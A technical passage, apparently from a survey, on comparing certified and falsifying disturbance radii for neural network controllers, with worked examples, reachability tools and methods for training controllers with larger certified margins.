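Measurements of both radii for the same neural controller still appear to be rare in 2025 and 2026. The yearly competition has separate verification and falsification categories with mostly different benchmarks, and recent papers usually measure only one of the two radii. The pendulum study by Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak comes closest, but it measures the size of the set of initial states for which the controller keeps its guarantees, not the size of the disturbance. The disturbance torque is at most 0.075 Nm, a tenth of the motor's limit.

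The guarantees depend on a storage function, which assigns a kind of energy to every state. The certified region consists of all states below a certain energy level. A bisection finds the highest level for which the verifier α,β-CROWN can prove the required conditions. Before the verifier runs on each level, a gradient-based search checks for violations.

With the original controller and storage function, the area that the search could not falsify and the area that the verifier certified were both 8.2. After training, they were 13.1 and 12.5, a ratio of 1.05. The study attributes this gap to looser bounds on the more complex storage function. A proof based on matrix inequalities certified an area of 0.16 for the original controller and storage function. The choice of verifier therefore changed the certified area by a factor of 51, or the width by a factor of about seven if the regions have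 similar shapes.

The search behind the perfect agreement at 8.2 tested the conditions on one particular storage function, not the behaviour of the pendulum. When Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak left the controller unchanged and trained only the storage function, the certified area rose to 10.8. The first certificate had therefore understated the region where the controller met its requirement, and the comparison did not reveal this. The same can happen with disturbance sizes. When a search attacks an intermediate condition of a proof, its result limits what that proof can certify but is not an upper bound on the true margin.

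### Finding the cause of a gap

An engineer can investigate a gap by changing one side at a time:

1. Check that both sides use the same model, control period, initial set, horizon, disturbance class and norm, and replay the violation on the verifier's model.
2. Refine the verifier and see whether the certified radius rises.
3. Strengthen the search and see whether the falsifying radius falls.
4. Run both tools on a similar loop whose true margin is known.
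5. If a gap remains, compute an inner approximation of the reachable set.

The gap can be large just because the proof and the search cover different classes of disturbance. The earlier loop x(k+1) = −x(k) + b tolerates a constant offset of 1 but a varying one of only 0.1. If the proof covers varying offsets and the search tries only constant ones, the falsifying radius will be 10 times the certified radius even if both tools are perfect.

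Suppose the plain-interval tool splits the state's range into equal pieces in every period of this section's invented loop. On a piece from a to b, with a ≥ 0, only the first neuron is active, and the next state is at most 1.2b − 0.7a + ε, which equals 0.5b + 0.7(b − a) + ε. The loss is now 0.7(b − a), which is proportional to the width of the piece, so finer splitting reduces it.

| Pieces per period | New half-width | Certified radius |
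|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9s + ε | 0.0378 |
| 2 | 1.2s + ε | 0.1343 |
| 20 | 0.57s + ε | 0.4575 |
| 200 | 0.507s + ε | 0.5100 |

An engineer who doesn't know the margin would learn from the second row that the first result was conservative by a factor of at least 3.5. If a violation were found at 0.52, the ratio of the falsifying radius to the certified radius in the last row would be only 1.02.

A different bound can achieve the same result without splitting. For a symmetric range, CROWN's rule gives the lower line for each ReLU a slope of 1 instead of 1/2. The next state is then at most 0.15x + 0.35s + ε, which never exceeds 0.5s + ε, so the tool certifies the full margin of 0.516. Another type of bound is therefore worth trying before splitting into thousands of pieces.

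A change meant to refine the analysis can make the computed bounds looser. In *RINO*, Goubault and Putot tested their reachability tool on a small nonlinear plant with a sigmoid network. When they shortened the time step from 0.05 to 0.01, the computed range of the first state variable at the end of the run grew from 0.052 to 0.094. They explain that a shorter step improves the approximation within each step but forces the tool to simplify its sets more often. If the certified radius falls after such a change, the earlier, larger radius remains valid.

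The horizon can also help locate the loss. The next table repeats the calculation for the invented loop, without splitting and with the original ReLU bounds.

| Steps | Plain intervals | Linear ReLU bounds | True margin | Single pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3448 | 0.5405 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0378 | 0.2696 | 0.516 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 0.1867 | 0.500 | 1 |

With plain intervals, the certified radius keeps falling by almost half with each step, while the true margin levels off at 0.5. If the certified radius collapses but the falsifying radius found by a strong search does not, errors are probably accumulating in the verifier. This pattern isn't proof, because the true margin of an unstable loop can also shrink quickly.

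The engineer can strengthen the search by starting with disturbances derived from the linearised loop. For the invented loop, the signs of the weights give the constant push. The engineer can also use a failed proof to decide where to search. In a second example from Julian and Kochenderfer, a network advises an aircraft to climb or descend to avoid another. Their proof failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. They attributed the failure to a pattern in which the pilot keeps following outdated advice while the network repeatedly reverses its advice. Such a pattern is a good starting point for a simulation. The proof also failed when the pilot could accelerate at up to half of gravity instead of a third, but half of gravity is not a falsifying radius without a concrete collision.

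Any linear controller can serve for the test with a known margin. If the plant is also linear, the formula in the previous section gives the true margin. The engineer writes each input x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), as in the invented loop, so that the tool still has to bound a network. If the verifier certifies 95% of the margin and the search overstates it by a factor of three, the search needs attention first. These factors will differ for the real controller, which is deeper and may act on a nonlinear plant, but there is little reason to trust a tool on that controller if it does badly on the linear one. Where an exact result exists for a network, such as the minimum noise from the tree search, the engineer can check a search against it directly.

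### Inner approximations

An inner approximation contains only states that the loop can reach under some allowed disturbance. If it overlaps the unsafe set, a violation exists, even if the calculation does not identify the disturbance that causes it. The smallest disturbance size that produces an overlap is therefore an upper bound on the true margin, and finding it does not require an optimiser, which might get stuck. *Under-Approximate Reachability Analysis for a Class of Linear Systems with Inputs* (2021) lists measuring the accuracy of over-approximations as another use of inner approximations.

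*Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2021) computes inner and outer bounds on a function's range from the same information about its slope. For f(x) = x² − x with x between 2 and 3, the value at the midpoint is 3.75 and the slope lies between 3 and 5. Since x can move 0.5 in either direction from the midpoint, f must cover at least 3.75 ± 1.5 (2.25 to 5.25) and cannot leave 3.75 ± 2.5 (1.25 to 6.25). These bounds prove that f violates an upper limit of 5 and meets a limit of 7. The exact range is 2 to 6, so f also violates a limit of 5.5, but the bounds cannot prove this because 5.5 lies between 5.25 and 6.25.

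Poor slope information weakens both bounds. Suppose a tool uses only the fact that each ReLU in the invented loop has a slope between 0 and 1. The slope from one state to the next then lies between 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 and 1.2. The outer bound must use 1.2, which gives a certified radius of 0.134. The inner bound must allow for the possibility that earlier disturbances have no effect, because the range of slopes includes zero. It can therefore count only the last disturbance, so the inner approximation reaches the unsafe set only above ε = 1.0, which is no better than the single pulse. An inner approximation can thus be as weak as a poor search, and it can even be empty.

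RINO applies the method to loops with neural networks. In one example, the first state variable should never exceed 1. The outer approximation crosses this limit, which alone could be a false alarm, but the inner approximation crosses it too, which proves that the requirement fails. The table gives the width of the computed range for several variables at the end of the run, calculated from the published intervals.

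| Variable | Outer width | Inner width | Inner / outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, lead car's position | 1.249 | 1.249 | 100% |
| Cruise control, following car's position | 1.141 | 0.843 | 74% |
| Cruise control, following car's speed | 0.113 | empty | – |
| Discrete-time mountain car, position | 0.188 | 0.095 | 51% |
| Small nonlinear plant with sigmoid network, first variable | 0.052 | 0.013 | 25% |

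The network does not control the lead car, so its two widths agree. A low percentage can result from an inner set that is too small, not only from an outer set that is too large. For the plant in the last row, simulated trajectories fill almost the whole outer range over the run, so most of the difference must come from the inner approximation. Simulation is therefore a useful third measurement when the two sets disagree.

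The widths in the table also describe each variable separately. If an unsafe set involves two variables, separate inner ranges cannot prove that the system reaches it. For example, two variables that are always equal may each cover the range from −1 to 1, but the state (1, −1) never occurs. RINO can compute joint inner sets, but these may be empty even when the separate ranges are not.

Goubault and Putot's published neural network experiments vary only the initial state. A user who adds a disturbance should treat it as an input that may take any allowed value, so that the inner set contains the states that RINO can show to be reachable under some disturbance. RINO can also compute the states that the loop can reach whatever the disturbance does, but a falsifying radius needs only one harmful disturbance.

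For linear loops, the gap between the inner and outer sets can be made as small as the user wants. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) computes an outer set and a bound on its distance from the exact set. Shrinking the outer set by this bound gives an inner set. Suppose a state must stay below 1, the outer set extends to 1.05 and the error is at most 0.1. The exact set then extends to between 0.95 and 1.05, so the loop may or may not be safe. The algorithm repeats the calculation with a smaller error. If the outer set now extends to 0.99, the loop is safe. If it extends to 1.03 with an error of at most 0.02, a violation is certain.

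The method also chooses the time step and other settings automatically. It applies to a neural controller only where the network acts as a fixed linear function, as a ReLU network does when none of its units switches. There, bisection on ε would yield a proof or a violation at every ε except those extremely close to the true margin, where the refinement might take too long to finish.

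## Training and choosing controllers for a larger certified range

An engineer who can still change the controller can try to maximise its certified radius c(θ), where θ denotes the controller's parameters, without losing too much ordinary performance. But computing c(θ) once takes a whole bisection, and training changes θ many thousands of times. Most methods therefore optimise something that takes less computation, such as the size of the reachable set at one fixed disturbance size.

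### Optimising the disturbance size and the controller together

*Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025) maximises the disturbance size ε directly. It extends the definition of resilience by taking the supremum over the controller's parameters as well as over ε. Its controllers are linear or polynomial functions of the state, not neural networks.

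For a linear plant and a controller u = α₁x + α₂, the margin formula for linear loops still applies, with A + Bα₁ in place of A. Because α₁ is now unknown and the formula contains powers of A + Bα₁, the linear program becomes a polynomial one. The formulation is exact, but the solver, Ipopt, finds local optima, so a better controller may exist.

In Ait Si and colleagues' example, a robot moving in a plane must be in one region at step 2 and in another from step 4 to step 6. The optimised controller tolerates disturbances of up to 0.0686. They give no margin for an ordinary controller on this task, so the gain from optimisation is unknown. They print the parameters to two or three decimals, and with these values the formula gives a margin of only about 0.064. Rounding can explain the difference, since the optimum leaves little slack in several constraints. An engineer should therefore certify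 the controller with the exact numbers that will run on the hardware.

The car-following example has a nonlinear plant with limited commands. Like the earlier motor example, it uses scenario optimisation, which tests only random disturbance sequences. The following car must reach one small target set at step 3 and another at step 4. The table gives the results for a linear controller, with a bound on the probability that a new random sequence breaks this requirement.

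| Random sequences | Disturbance size found | Bound on the probability (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.039 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.0367 | 20% |
| 500 | 0.0305 | 4.6% |

The size falls as the number of sequences grows, because with few sequences the optimiser can fit the controller to them specifically. None of these sizes is a certified radius. In a simulation of the controller from the middle row, a few trajectories miss the second target even though their disturbances are within the reported bound.

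A quadratic controller optimised on 100 sequences reaches 0.078 according to the paper's text and 0.045 according to a figure caption. Both values exceed the linear controller's 0.0367, but a controller with more parameters can also overfit the sampled sequences more easily. A neural network, with thousands of weights, would probably be more prone to this.

### Putting bounds into the training loss

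*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for training neural controllers to withstand errors of up to ε in every component of the observed state. In ordinary training, the controller receives one observation, and a second network, the critic, estimates the future reward of its command. The set-based method instead passes a zonotope of all observations within ε through the controller to obtain a set of possible commands. It adds the logarithm of this set's width to the loss, so training favours controllers whose commands vary little under noise.

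The controllers are ReLU networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. After training, CORA computes the reachable set of the closed loop and uses it to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the reward. Wendl and colleagues could verify their controllers for noise up to nine times as large as for controllers trained with standard or adversarial methods. Few synthesis papers measure such gains in the tolerated disturbance. On a quadrotor that moves only vertically, the proof of stability held at a noise level of 0.15, although training had used 0.1.

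The gain also carried over to tools other than CORA. On a navigation task, CROWN-Reach took 21 s to verify the new controller and 130 s to verify the standard one, while JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the new one.

These controllers lose some nominal performance. The variant that penalises only the width of the command set performs best under large noise, but it can do worse than standard training when there is little or no noise. Its quadrotor moves more slowly and reaches the goal later. Wendl and colleagues recover some of the lost performance by also penalising the spread of the critic's estimates. Ten training epochs for this quadrotor take 1.6 s with standard training, 2.8 s with the penalty on commands and 7.9 s when the sets also pass through the critic.

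Shen and Chou penalise the width of the reachable set over the whole horizon, for a fixed uncertainty in the initial state. They start with a one-step horizon and lengthen it gradually, because early in training the sets can become so large that the loss is useless. Over 1,000 random initial sets, the trained models and controllers had substantially tighter reachable sets and slightly worse prediction or tracking. The reachable sets were also closer in volume to those estimated from 64 simulated trajectories each, so the over-approximation was smaller. Because the initial uncertainty was fixed, the experiment did not test how much larger it could have been.

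A proof condition can also serve as the loss. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a controller together with a measure of distance between states to make the closed loop contracting. This means that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially in this distance while they and the shortest path between them stay in a given region. CROWN bounds the matrix in the contraction condition over the entire region. The loss reaches zero only when these bounds prove the condition, so a controller trained to zero loss needs no separate verification run.

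For a quadrotor with ten states, checking the condition at every corner of the bounds would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ matrices. A theorem about interval matrices reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons in 644 s and certified a region that includes roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees. They give no numerical baseline, but they note that earlier guarantees based on sampling were intractable in ten dimensions.

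The certificate covers a region of states, and the model contains no disturbance. A standard argument from contraction theory can convert the result into a bound on the effect of disturbances. With the published constants, a disturbance of Euclidean size w in the rates of change of the state moves a trajectory at most about 71w from its reference. A quadrotor that starts exactly at its hovering state would therefore stay in the region for w up to about 0.0055, which is small for such a large region. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave two gaps for future work. The controller's commands have no limits, and there is no proof that trajectories stay in the region; some simulated ones leave it and come back.

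### Retraining on counterexamples

An engineer can also use a falsification search to find disturbances that make the controller fail, add them to the training data, retrain the controller and search again. Wendl and colleagues compared their method with three kinds of adversarial training, which expose the controller to attacks on its observations. For two of these attacks, the controller trained against the attack performed better under it than a standard controller did, but its guaranteed performance was no better. Either other attacks still harmed these controllers or their networks were as hard to bound as before, and the guaranteed value alone is not enough to tell which.

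Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak instead train on counterexamples to the conditions of their proof. They use a gradient-based search to look for combinations of state, disturbance and model error that violate these conditions, and store the worst ones in a buffer for later training steps. Another term in the loss rewards a larger certified region. The controller is a small recurrent network with two internal states and eight neurons.

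In the pendulum experiment from the previous section, most of the 78-fold increase in certified area compared with the matrix inequalities came from changing the verifier. Training the storage function contributed a factor of 1.32, and training the controller as well contributed a factor of only 1.16.

In Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak's other experiment, with the pendulum's gain uncertain by 25%, the matrix inequalities certified an area of 0.80 for the original controller, and α,β-CROWN certified 6.0. Training the storage function raised the α,β-CROWN area to 7.1, and training the controller as well raised it to 8.1. Training and verification together took 115 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for verifying the original controller. The paper does not compare how well the controllers perform without disturbances.

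The error size stays fixed at 25% throughout, so the larger area does not show that the new controller tolerates a larger error. It might fail at 30% where the original would not. To find out, an engineer would fix the set of initial states and bisect on the error size for both controllers.

### Why the certified radius can rise

Training can increase a certified radius by making the controller tolerate larger disturbances or parameter changes, or by making its network easier to bound. For example, training may keep the inputs of many ReLUs away from zero, so that bounding those ReLUs adds no error. The certified radius can then grow even if the closed loop behaves much as before.

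Harapanahalli and colleagues give an example in which the controller and plant stay the same and only the ease of bounding changes. They write one contraction condition as two algebraically equivalent formulas, whose value must not be positive. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5 for the first formula and from −5 to 0 for the second, so only the second proves the condition.

Making a controller easier to bound can hide a loss of tolerance to disturbances. The invented loop from the previous section, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), starts at 0 and must stay between −1 and 1 for five steps. Its two-neuron network now has an adjustable gain K, so that u = −K ReLU(x) + K ReLU(−x) = −Kx. The table compares three gains.

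| Gain K | True margin | Certified with plain intervals | Certified with linear ReLU bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| 0.7 | 0.516 | 0.038 | 0.270 |
| 1.2 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.434 |

Plain intervals rank these controllers in the reverse order of their true margins. They do not track the link between state and command, so a higher gain appears only to add uncertainty. Maximising the radius they certify would give K = 0, which switches the controller off. Moving from K = 0.7 to K = 0 would increase the certified radius 3.5-fold but cut the true margin to about a quarter of its value. Maximising the radius certified with the linear ReLU bounds would instead give K = 1.2, which also has the largest true margin.

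A penalty on the width of the command set has a similar weakness. A controller that ignores its sensors always has a command set of zero width, so only the reward term prevents training from producing such a controller.

### Repeating the search and ranking controllers

Repeating the falsification search after training helps separate the two causes. In the invented loop, a search over constant pushes finds violations just above 0.516 for K = 0.7 and just above 0.134 for K = 0. The falsifying radius falls while the plain-interval certificate rises, so the apparent improvement is suspect.

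Suppose that c₀ and r₀ are the certified and falsifying radii before training and that c₁ and r₁ are those afterwards. If c₁ is larger than r₀, the true margin has certainly grown, because the old margin was at most r₀ and the new one is at least c₁. If c₁ is smaller than r₀, the two causes are harder to separate:

- If c rises and r barely changes, the network has probably become easier to bound.
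- If both rise by a similar factor, the controller probably tolerates more, provided that the search is as strong as before.

The proviso matters because training can weaken the search. A controller trained against one attack may resist that attack and still fail under another, as the comparison by Wendl and colleagues suggests. A network whose output hardly changes near the current observation also gives a gradient-based attack little gradient to follow. The search after training should therefore include methods not used in training, and it should use fresh starting points and the same number of simulations for both controllers.

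Wendl and colleagues also trained controllers for a simulated hopping robot that is too complex for current verification tools. Set-based training made the controllers more robust to random noise and to an adversarial attack. These tests did not use a verifier, so easier bounding cannot explain the improvement, and at least some of the benefit of set-based training seems to be real tolerance of disturbances.

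The same comparison of radii applies to two finished controllers. Controller B certainly tolerates more than controller A if B's certified radius exceeds A's falsifying radius. In the invented loop, plain intervals place the margin for K = 0 at 0.134 and the margin for K = 0.7 between 0.038 and 0.516, so they do not determine which controller tolerates more. The linear ReLU bounds raise the lower end for K = 0.7 to 0.270, which exceeds 0.134, so K = 0.7 certainly tolerates more.

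Extra verification time is worth spending on the controller with the wider bracket, even if its certified radius is smaller. Giving every candidate the same time limit favours networks that are easy to bound. If the brackets still overlap at the end, the ranking is unproven, and the engineer may have to choose on nominal performance.

Training can also maximize performance from the start, with the margin as a constraint. Junnarkar and colleagues do this in their work on stability margins by alternating between a training step that raises the reward and a correction that moves the controller to nearby parameters for which a proof exists. If the controller still has a proof after the training step, they skip the correction, which saves computation. An engineer could train controllers this way for several margins and plot the reward against the margin to see how much each increase in the margin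 reduces performance.
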